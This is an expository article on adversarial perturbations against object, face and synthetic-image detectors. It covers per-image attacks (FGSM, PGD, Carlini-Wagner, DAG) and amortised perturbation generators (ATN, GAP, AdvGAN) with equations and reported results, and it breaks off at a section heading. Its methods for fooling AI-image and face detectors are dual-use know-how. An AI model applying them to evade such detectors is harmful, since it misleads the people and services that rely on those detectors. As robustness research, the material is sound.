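# Amortised adversarial perturbations against fixed image detectors

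## Image detectors and adversarial perturbations

An image detector is a neural network that predicts what a picture contains or where it came from. An object detector outputs boxes around the things in an image, each with a class ("dog", "car") and a confidence score. A face detector is an object detector with a single class. A synthetic-image detector gives the whole image one score for how likely it is that an AI system made it. Adding the right faint pattern to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the output of either type badly wrong, a failure with no close parallel in human vision. This pattern is called an adversarial perturbation.

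An attacker can find an adversarial perturbation in two ways. A per-image attack runs a fresh optimisation for every image. An amortised attack trains a second network, a perturbation generator, that outputs a pattern for any image in a single pass. It is called amortised because the generator is trained once for all later images. Amortised attacks take their losses and size limits from per-image attacks, and they have the same difficulty with object detectors.

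### How an object detector arrives at its boxes

Faster R-CNN is the detector most often used as a target. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes it as a leading choice where accuracy matters. Ren, He and colleagues, in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), built it around a shared feature network, or backbone. The backbone is a stack of convolutional layers, pretrained to classify images, that turns the picture into a coarse grid of features. A 1000 × 600 pixel image produces a grid of about 60 × 40 positions.

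At each position, a small network considers nine reference boxes ("anchors") in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 for the whole image. For each anchor, it outputs a score for whether the box contains any object and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit. The adjusted boxes are called proposals. Most are near-copies of each other, so the detector applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the rest. About 2,000 proposals remain, and at test time the best 300 pass to a second stage. That stage uses the backbone's features inside each proposal to score every class plus "background" and adjust the box again. The detector then discards boxes below a confidence threshold and removes the remaining duplicates with another round of suppression.

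The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third.

A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a human-drawn box passes some threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as one number per class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over the classes. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, which has 20 classes, Ren and colleagues report an mAP of 69.9% for Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone. On COCO, which has 80 classes, researchers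 also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so COCO and PASCAL scores are not comparable. An attack is stronger if it leaves the detector with a lower mAP.

The number of objects an attack makes vanish depends partly on the detector's confidence threshold. mAP covers all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) raised the threshold of their face detector from 0.6 to 0.8 because it reported faces too readily. A perturbation that lowers a face's score from 0.9 to 0.7 would make the face vanish at the new threshold but not at the original one.

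### Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

An attacker has to change only one output per image to fool a classifier. To make a dog vanish from a detector's output, the attacker has to lower the scores of all the boxes that cover the dog reasonably well, and there can be hundreds of these overlapping proposals. If the perturbation lowers only the top score, non-maximum suppression keeps a near-copy of that box that it would otherwise have discarded, and the dog is still detected.

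Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* that an image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes. They also encountered the problem that the proposals depend on the image. Once the attacker has changed the image, the detector may produce different proposals, and the second stage may classify those correctly.

Lu and colleagues had further reasons to expect failure. The second stage resizes the features inside each box, which could well scramble a delicate pattern, and in some detectors pixels outside a box contribute to its label. They also note that Faster R-CNN still reliably detected stop signs that other researchers had altered to fool a classifier. But when they optimised against the detector itself, tiny changes to a single image were enough to make it miss a stop sign or a face. They needed large, obvious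 changes only when one pattern had to work across many views of the object. Detectors are therefore harder to fool in the sense that more outputs have to fail at once, which does not necessarily require a larger perturbation.

The number of outputs depends on the detector's design. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, while one-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the separate proposal step and predict boxes and classes directly from a grid or from anchors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found two-stage detectors harder to attack, possibly because each of their features depends on a smaller patch of the image. Transformer detectors do away with anchors and duplicate removal. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first prominent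 one, DETR, which has a fixed number of slots (100 on COCO, according to the 2023 review *Object Detection with Transformers*). Each slot outputs one box with a class, or "no object", and training pairs every real object with exactly one slot. An attacker then faces a hundred outputs instead of thousands. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) found DETR about as vulnerable to the classic attacks as convolutional detectors, even when the attack targeted only its class predictions.

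### Detectors of AI-made images

A synthetic-image detector only assigns a score to a single image and compares that score with a threshold to classify the image as real or synthetic. It is therefore a two-class classifier, and attacks designed for classifiers apply to it without modification.

Recall, the share of AI-made images that a detector flags, is the key measure here. If a detector flags 950 of 1,000 AI-made images, its recall is 95%. If an attacker perturbs the same images and the detector then flags only 100 of them, recall falls to 10%. Recall does not count real photographs, so a detector that flags every image has a recall of 100% even though it is useless. A recall figure therefore means little without the rate of false alarms on real images at the same threshold.

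### Perturbations and their budgets

Write the image as $x$, a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 with three colour values per pixel, and the perturbation as $\delta$. The detector receives $x' = x + \delta$, and every value of $x'$ must still lie between 0 and 1. Without some limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could paint the whole image black. Two limits, or budgets, dominate:

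$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

An L-infinity budget of 16/255 is a common choice. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget, about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale, lets the attacker move each value by at most 16 steps. A value of 128 can end up anywhere from 112 to 144. The budget doesn't limit how many values change. A 1000 × 600 image has 1.8 million of them, and a perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere has an L2 length of $\sqrt{1{,}800{,}000} \times 16/255 \approx 84$. An attacker with an L2 budget of 84 and no other limit could instead turn a black square of about 49 × 49 pixels white. The two resulting images would look very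 different, even though they are the same L2 distance from the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no such norm is a perfect measure of what people perceive.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation for why such a small change can have a large effect, starting with a linear model whose output is the weighted sum $w^\top x$. Adding $\delta$ changes the output by $w^\top \delta$. If the attacker sets each $\delta_i$ to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to match the sign of the weight $w_i$, all the contributions add up, and the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of weights. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no single change exceeds $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same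 size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them close to linear because that makes them easier to train.

### Attacks that start afresh for each image

The linear argument leads straight to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues. Run the image through the network, compute the loss $J$ that training would have minimised, and use backpropagation to get the gradient of $J$ with respect to each colour value instead of each weight. Then move every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

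$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and $y$ for the correct answer. The method needs only one gradient, and on handwritten digits, with a large $\epsilon$ of 0.25, it gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

FGSM trusts a straight-line approximation over the whole distance, and for a deep network that approximation gets worse as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

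1. Start from a random point inside the budget around $x$.
2. Take an FGSM step of some small size $\alpha$.
3. If any value has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit (the projection).
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that PGD is the "ultimate" first-order adversary, meaning the strongest attack that uses only gradients. This is an empirical claim about how the loss behaves within the perturbation budget, and it has not been proved. It has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

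Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage. Their L2 attack fixes the damage, a chosen wrong class $t$, and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ before it converts scores to probabilities. The second term is positive as long as some other class scores higher than $t$ and drops to zero once $t$ has the highest score, after which only the size of the perturbation matters. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimise over $w$, which can take any value. If the constant $c$ is too small, the attack never moves away from the original image, and if it is too large, the optimiser reaches the wrong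 class with a larger perturbation than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the second term, and the best and the worst differed by a factor of three in quality.

These three methods were originally developed for classifiers. Xie and colleagues designed Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) for networks that classify many targets at once. In an object detector, these targets are the proposals.

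1. Collect the proposals that overlap a real object and give its class some confidence (both above 0.1). Assign each one a wrong label, using one random reshuffling of the classes per image.
2. Find the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. These form the active set.
3. For every proposal in the active set, compute the gradient that raises the score of the wrong label and lowers that of the right one. Add these gradients together.
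4. Rescale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and add it to the image.
5. Stop when the active set is empty, or after 150 rounds.

Because a detector's proposals can change as the image is perturbed, DAG attacks far more proposals than the detector would normally keep. Xie and colleagues raised the overlap at which non-maximum suppression deletes a box from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. With boxes this dense, any new proposal lies within a few pixels of one already attacked, and the error tends to carry over.

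DAG reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 69.14% to 5.92%. It has no fixed L-infinity budget, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was only 0.0015 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a seventieth of what a perturbation at the full 16/255 would produce. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations before adding them to the images. The mAP was then 68.68%, barely below that of the clean images. The damage comes almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size, much as the linear argument predicts.

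### What the attacker can get at

All four attacks need gradients from the target network for every image they alter, so they require white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access has neither, and can at most submit images and read the boxes and scores that the detector returns. Such attackers commonly compute the perturbation on a surrogate detector that they do have and hope that it transfers to the target, but it often transfers poorly. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ZFNet backbone. These cut that detector's mAP from 58.70% to 3.61%, but cut the VGG-16 version's only from 69.14% to 66.01%. Nguyen and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a defence's architecture but not its weights.

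Attacks that use perturbation generators are called semi-white-box because the attacker needs the detector's gradients to train the generator but needs no access to the detector afterwards. Someone who had a copy of the detector for a week could keep attacking it for as long as its operator doesn't change the weights.

A perturbation can also be universal or image-specific. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Once found, it needs no further optimisation, but it cannot adapt to where the objects are in each image. PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAG produce image-specific perturbations, and so does a perturbation generator, because its output depends on its input image.

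### The bill for each image

Each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the detector. FGSM takes one step per image. PGD takes as many as the attacker chooses, usually tens. DAG averaged 41 iterations against Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 and 47 against the ZFNet version. When comparing their objective functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search for $c$ with 10,000 steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. They deliberately used more steps than necessary. They report that most runs come within 5% of the optimum after 1,000 steps, but even a shorter version of the attack needs thousands of steps per image.

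Ren and colleagues timed their VGG-16 detector at 198 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the period. At that speed, the forward passes alone for 41 rounds of DAG take about eight seconds per image, or over eleven hours for the 4,952 images of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. Newer hardware shortens these times, but DAG still takes at least forty times as long as running the detector once. This hardly matters for a handful of images, but it matters a great deal for someone who wants to alter streaming video or every picture sent through an upload service, or for a defender who wants fresh adversarial examples at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training on adversarial examples had been impractical when each example required its own slow optimisation.

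An amortised attack trains a perturbation generator once instead of optimising a perturbation for each image. If training takes as much compute as a million gradient steps, and DAG uses 40 steps per image, the two attacks use equal compute at 25,000 images. After that, each new image requires only one forward pass through the generator, which may be much smaller than the detector. However, the generator does not fit the perturbation to each image as closely as an optimiser would, a loss known as the amortisation gap.

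## Training a perturbation generator through a frozen network

Training a perturbation generator uses the same gradients as PGD, but backpropagates them through the image into the generator and updates the generator's weights instead of the image. The detector's weights stay frozen. The earliest designs attacked classifiers. They apply directly to synthetic-image detectors, and the same procedure works for object detectors if the loss covers many boxes at once.

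### One training step

Call the frozen network $f$, the perturbation generator $G$ and the generator's weights $\phi$. The altered image is $x' = x + G_\phi(x)$. Given $N$ training images, the attacker looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell_{\text{fool}}\big(f(x_i')\big) + \beta\, d(x_i', x_i)\Big]$$

The fooling loss $\ell_{\text{fool}}$ is low when the frozen network's output is wrong in the way the attacker wants. The generator could achieve this by replacing the whole image, so the similarity loss $d$, often the squared L2 distance, penalises differences from the original. Because $d$ alone is lowest when the image is unchanged, the generator is trained on both losses, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much fooling the attacker will give up for a fainter perturbation.

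For one image, the chain rule gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi L = \left(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\!f}\,\ell_{\text{fool}} + \beta\,\nabla_{x'} d\right]$$

Backpropagation computes this from the detector's output backwards:

1. The generator produces a perturbation, the frozen network processes the altered image, and the fooling loss gives a gradient for each output score ($\nabla_{\!f}\,\ell_{\text{fool}}$).
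2. That gradient passes back through the network's layers, which multiply it by their fixed weights. The result is one number for each colour value of $x'$: how much the fooling loss would change if that value rose slightly. FGSM takes the sign of this same quantity.
3. The gradient of the similarity loss joins it and pulls each value back towards the original.
4. Since $x'$ is just $x$ plus the perturbation, the gradient for the altered image is also the gradient for the perturbation. It continues back through the generator's layers to $\phi$.
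5. The optimiser updates $\phi$ and leaves $f$ alone.

Suppose the "image" is a single pixel, the frozen network outputs three times its value, and the attacker wants a low output. The generator outputs $\phi x$, starting from $\phi = 0$. For a pixel of 0.5, the score is 1.5. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixel is 3, so its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. (The squared distance has zero gradient when there is no perturbation, so it doesn't affect this first step.) With a step size of 0.01, $\phi$ moves to −0.015, which perturbs the pixel by −0.0075 and lowers the score to 1.4775. The same $\phi$ would perturb a pixel of 0.8 by −0.012, although the step didn't use that pixel, whereas a per-image attack would have changed only the first pixel.

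Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, shows that a per-image attack is a special case of training a generator. If the generator ignores its input and outputs its own weights, and the training set is a single image, then training it is ordinary gradient descent on that image. Amos hypothesises from this that amortisation should work best on problems that a gradient-based optimiser can already solve from scratch. Adversarial perturbations fit that description well, since PGD and DAG find them this way.

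The weights of $f$ must stay fixed because otherwise the optimiser could lower the loss by ruining $f$, and the perturbations would then be useless against the intact copy in use. Training also requires an unbroken gradient path from the loss to the generator. Non-maximum suppression either keeps a box or deletes it, and this decision provides no useful gradient, so attacks on object detectors usually compute the loss from the scores before that stage.

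### Why nobody has to label the images

Unlike a detector, a perturbation generator can be trained on any large collection of unlabelled images, because the attacker only needs to change the frozen network's output, which can be found by running the network on the clean image. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong output in advance. For an untargeted attack, the attacker treats the network's output on the clean image as correct and trains the generator to push the output away from it. If the network is an object detector, the boxes it finds in the clean image can serve as the labels.

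When the network is wrong about the clean image, pushing its output away from that answer may correct the error. This problem is rare if the network is accurate, and the attacker can avoid it by using human labels where they exist.

The attacker also doesn't need examples of good perturbations. One could run PGD on every training image and train the generator to copy the results, an approach Amos calls regression-based, but this is slow and fails when an image has several equally good perturbations. For example, suppose the score is the product of two pixel values, both currently zero, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The perturbations (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) both lower the score to its minimum of −0.01. A generator trained on an even mixture of the two with a squared-error loss would learn their average, (0, 0), which leaves the image unchanged. Training directly on the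 fooling loss avoids this problem because either perturbation minimises the loss, though the generator can still get stuck in a local optimum.

### Redrawing the image or adding to it

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained such generators against classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. They compared their method to a development in artistic style transfer, where researchers first optimised each picture separately and later trained a network to stylise pictures in one pass.

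They trained two kinds of network with the same objective. One outputs a perturbation, which is added to the image as above. The other, an "adversarial autoencoder", outputs a complete new image, so it has to learn to copy the picture as well as fool the classifier.

All of Baluja and Fischer's attacks were targeted. To set the desired output, they took the classifier's output on the clean image, raised the target class to $\alpha = 1.5$ times the highest probability, and rescaled everything to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a digit probabilities of 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the target is "7". The new value for "7" is 1.05, the total is 1.95, and the desired output after rescaling is 0.54 for "7", 0.36 for "3" and 0.10 for "8". The fooling loss is the squared distance between this desired output and the classifier's output on the altered image. Because the other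 classes keep their order, the output has to change less than it would under the more obvious loss, which demands a probability of 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. Baluja and Fischer hoped that the picture would then need to change less too.

On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, they trained ten networks for each setting, one per target digit, against a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. All of these redrew the whole image. Success here means that the classifier assigned the target digit:

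| Generator | $\beta = 0.010$ | $\beta = 0.005$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, fully connected output | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional throughout | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

A lower $\beta$ made every design more successful but made the digits look less like the originals. At the highest $\beta$, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the generator could turn into a 1. When an attack succeeded, the reranking kept the original digit second in the classifier's output between 91.7% and 97.5% of the time.

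The attacks transferred badly to other classifiers. Generators that succeeded on 82.5% of test digits against the classifier they were trained against succeeded on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others trained on the same data. One of the four had the same architecture and differed only in its random starting weights, and success against it was 15.7%. Training against three classifiers at once, with one fooling loss for each, raised success against the two classifiers left out of training from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1% at the same $\beta$. Of these two, the one that shared its architecture with a training target was still harder to fool, so the generators seem to have exploited the particular weights more than the architecture.

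For photographs, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, a strong classifier at the time, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They trained one generator design as both an autoencoder and a perturbation network, for four target classes. The autoencoder succeeded on 83.0% to 92.1% of 1,000 test images, depending on the target class. The perturbation network succeeded on 43.2% to 66.0% for three of the classes but only 0.2% for "volcano", even though they had used that class to choose the training settings.

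This comparison is not a clear one, because the two versions were not constrained to make changes of the same size. The autoencoders altered wide areas of each picture. They had trouble reproducing sharp edges, which kept the similarity loss from falling below a certain level in detailed regions, and they tended to put the adversarial signal there, where further errors added little to the loss. The perturbation networks barely changed most pixels and concentrated large changes at the edges and corners, with almost the same pattern for every image.

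Each generator trained for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, which took 128,000 single-image forward and backward passes through the classifier. DAG averaged 41 rounds per image, so it could attack about 3,100 images with the same number of passes. This is only a rough estimate of the break-even point, because it leaves out the generator's own computation and the search for good settings, and the two attacks had different targets. Still, it suggests that a generator can save more computation than its training used within thousands of images rather than millions.

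### Building in a size limit

With a similarity loss, the attacker chooses $\beta$ and finds out afterwards how large the perturbations are. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP), criticised Adversarial Transformation Networks for this lack of a fixed bound. They removed the similarity loss and put the limit into the network itself. After the generator produces a raw pattern $G_\phi(x)$, a final step multiplies it by

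$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|G_\phi(x)\|_p}\right)$$

where $p$ is 2 or infinity. They describe this as scaling to a fixed norm, but the formula only sets a maximum: it shrinks a pattern that exceeds the budget and leaves a smaller one as it is. In practice a generator trained only to fool has every reason to use the whole budget. The altered image then has its values clipped to the valid range before the frozen network processes it.

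Scaling affects the pattern differently from PGD's projection. If the L-infinity budget is 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale and the raw pattern has one value of 40 while all the others are 10, PGD would cut the 40 to 10 and keep the rest. Scaling would divide every value by four, reducing the others to 2.5. A single large value therefore leaves most of the budget unused at the other pixels, so the generator does better to spread its changes evenly. Poursaeed and colleagues found this in universal patterns trained with an L-infinity limit, which used close to the maximum at every pixel. With an L2 limit, the pattern instead had a bird-like shape in one corner.

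The same architecture can produce image-specific or universal perturbations. For an image-specific perturbation, the generator takes the image as input. For a universal one, it takes a fixed pattern of random noise, so its output is fixed once training ends. The attacker can then save that output and discard the generator.

For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues used $-\log H$ as the fooling loss, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the true label, which normal training minimises. Because $H$ has no upper limit, a generator trained with $-H$ could keep lowering its loss by raising $H$ on images that already fool the network. The logarithm divides each image's gradient by its current $H$, so an image with $H = 0.1$ gets a hundred times the weight of one with $H = 10$. They also used an alternative loss that avoids the need for true labels by targeting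 the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image. Both losses gave competitive results.

With an L-infinity budget of 10 steps, the image-specific version changed the predictions of Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, on 98.3% of 50,000 test photographs, and those of the older VGG-16 on 80.8%. Poursaeed and colleagues also applied the method to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. This is closer to attacking an object detector because many outputs have to fail at once. The image-specific perturbations reduced this network's mean IoU across classes to 2.1%.

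They report that generating one perturbation takes 0.28 milliseconds against Inception-v3 but 336 milliseconds for a street scene, with the same general type of generator. The street scenes have only about six times as many pixels, which can hardly explain a 1,200-fold difference. The shorter time may be an average over a large batch, or may exclude part of the computation.

### Adding a discriminator

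Norms measure visible damage only crudely. Some of Baluja and Fischer's networks left checkerboard patterns that a person would spot at once, but squared distance gives no special weight to regular patterns. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with a second trainable network. Its method, AdvGAN, borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

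In AdvGAN the discriminator $D$ receives both original and altered images and outputs the probability that an image is an original. The perturbation generator tries to lower that accuracy. The full objective has three parts:

$$L = \ell_{\text{fool}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, L_{\text{hinge}}$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x) + \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)\big], \qquad L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

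Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over images, and $\alpha$ is a weight unrelated to the reranking constant. The fooling loss is the margin from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The perturbation generator minimises $L$, while the discriminator maximises $L_{\text{GAN}}$. The generator gets gradients from both the frozen classifier and the discriminator, which keeps adapting to the traces the generator currently leaves.

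The hinge also differs from a plain L2 penalty, which pulls every perturbation towards zero, however small it already is. The hinge is zero up to a length of $c$ and rises only beyond it. Unlike GAP's scaling step, this penalty does not guarantee that perturbations stay within $c$, and a generator could exceed it if that improved the fooling loss enough.

Xiao and colleagues tested the parts separately on MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. With the fooling loss and a plain L2 penalty, which they describe as similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective, the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time. Replacing the penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The last gain is surprising because the discriminator is meant to make images look realistic, and the reason for it is not clear from the experiment. The experiment covers only one small dataset,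 and the 86.2% is not a fair score for Adversarial Transformation Networks, since the version tested had no reranked target. Poursaeed and colleagues had tried combining their fooling loss with a discriminator for universal perturbations, and got worse results.

The evidence on realism is even weaker. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of photographs, one original and one altered, and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. But the L-infinity budget was only 0.01, small enough that most perturbations would be hard to see, and they did not compare their generator with one trained without the discriminator.

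Xiao and colleagues report generating 1,000 altered images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation-based attack. These times exclude training. Their attack succeeded far less often against targets trained on adversarial examples. They also introduced the term "semi-whitebox".

AdvGAN can also attack a classifier whose weights the attacker doesn't have. The attacker trains a copy to reproduce the target's outputs and passes gradients through the copy. When Xiao and colleagues trained the copy once on ordinary images and then froze it, the attack succeeded only 10.3% and 13.3% of the time against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, which sort tiny photographs into ten classes. In a second version, they alternated between training the generator and updating the copy using the target's outputs on the newly altered images, which raised the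 success rates to 78.5% and 81.8%. The first copy had matched the target on ordinary images but not on the adversarial images the attack depends on. The second version requires the attacker to keep querying the target during training.

GAP and AdvGAN both kept the core of Baluja and Fischer's method, a feed-forward network trained by gradients through a fixed target. Both output a perturbation instead of redrawing the image, a choice Poursaeed and colleagues justified by the better control it gives over the perturbation's size. Both also replaced the plain distance penalty with an explicit limit and dropped the reranked target. GAP kept the idea of training against several networks at once. The two papers take different positions on the discriminator, and their experiments differ too much to show which is right.

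### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the price of producing every perturbation from one set of weights. To define it exactly, write $\ell(x')$ for the fooling loss on an altered image and $\epsilon$ for the budget. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell\big(x_i + G_\phi(x_i)\big) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x_i + \delta)\Big]$$

The gap cannot be negative as long as the generator stays within the budget, because the second term is the best possible result for each image.

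Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured such gaps in a different setting. A variational autoencoder learns to summarise each image as a short code and to reconstruct the image from it. Its encoder predicts in a single pass which codes suit an image. The encoder is also an amortised optimiser, because it replaces a separate search for the best codes for each image. Cremer and colleagues ran that search on a sample of training images and compared the results with the encoder's predictions.

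The total shortfall has two sources. The encoder describes the suitable codes with a simple type of probability distribution. Even the best distribution of that type may not fit the codes well (the approximation gap), and the encoder may not find the best one (the amortisation gap). The amortisation gap was 1.34 of a total 2.77 nats, a unit of log-probability, on MNIST, 4.22 of 7.28 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 37.47 of 52.22 on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. It was thus a larger share of the total on the harder datasets. Increasing the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

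One experiment on amortised inference resembles training against a frozen detector. It fixed the part of the model that reconstructs images and trained a replacement encoder with no hidden layers. The amortisation gap was 43.22 nats, and it fell to about 13 nats when the new encoder's output distribution was given extra learned layers. A network that is too simple for its task can therefore have a large amortisation gap even when its target is fixed.

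A bigger network is not a complete remedy. Cremer and colleagues found that the encoders overfitted, so the gap was wider on new images than on training images, and a larger encoder made this worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder's capacity to improve its performance on new data. By analogy, a perturbation generator with a small gap on its training images could have a much larger one on the images an attacker wants to alter.

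One can measure the gap for an attack in the same way, by running PGD on each test image with the same budget and subtracting its average loss from the generator's. PGD may miss the true minimum, so the measured difference is a lower bound on the real gap. The attacker can also run the detector once on each output and use a per-image attack wherever the generator failed. Amos recommends this kind of fallback for amortised methods in general. However, it removes the main advantage of a semi-white-box attack, because the attacker again needs access to the detector.

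Amos also writes that amortisation tends to succeed when the best solution changes smoothly and predictably with the input, the inputs are of a limited kind, and the solution has at most hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A perturbation for a 1000 × 600 image has far more, at 1.8 million. But Amos's main warning concerns tasks that need accurate solutions, and an attack often does not need one, because a perturbation that lowers a face's score just below the detector's threshold prevents its detection as well as the best possible perturbation would.

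### Two toy cases

How much a generator gains from looking at the image depends on how much the best perturbation varies between images. For a linear score it does not vary at all. Take the score $2x_1 - x_2$ for an image with two pixels, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and an attacker who wants the score as low as possible. The best choice is to lower the first pixel by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.3 whatever the image was. A single universal perturbation is optimal everywhere, and a generator that ignores its input has an amortisation gap of zero. (This leaves aside pixels that are already at the end of their valid range.)

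Now let the score be the product $x_1 x_2$, with the same budget and two images, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Negative values are unrealistic for pixels but keep the arithmetic simple. Both images have a score of 1. The best perturbation for the first is $(-0.1, -0.1)$, which gives $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. For the second it is $(0.1, 0.1)$, which also gives 0.81. If the attacker has to use one perturbation $(a, b)$ for both, the average score is

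$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+a)(1+b) + (-1+a)(-1+b)\big] = 1 + ab$$

The lowest value within the budget is 0.99, at $(0.1, -0.1)$ or $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The gap is $0.99 - 0.81 = 0.18$, and the shared perturbation has almost no effect. Gradient descent starting from zero perturbation would also never move, because the gradients for the two images there, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, cancel exactly.

This gap comes from ignoring the image, not from amortisation itself. A generator that outputs $-0.1$ times its input gives the best perturbation for both images, so it has no gap.

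Real networks lie somewhere between these cases. Even if a network is close to linear around each image, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, the weights of that linear approximation can differ from one image to the next, as they do for the product. The GAP experiments give some idea of how much this matters, since Poursaeed and colleagues trained both kinds of perturbation with an L-infinity budget of 10 steps:

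| Target network and attack | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, any wrong answer | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, any wrong answer | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3, any wrong answer | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3, a chosen class (average of ten) | 52.0% | 89.1% |

Adapting the perturbation to each image helped most when the attacker wanted a particular class. It made little difference for untargeted attacks on the two VGG networks, much as in the linear case. On VGG-16, the image-specific generator fooled the network on 2.9 percentage points fewer images than the universal pattern did. The best perturbation for each image can never be worse than a universal pattern, because the attacker could always reuse that pattern. At least 2.9 points of the generator's shortfall must therefore come from the generator or its training, not from the size of the budget.

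## A perturbation generator trained against a face detector

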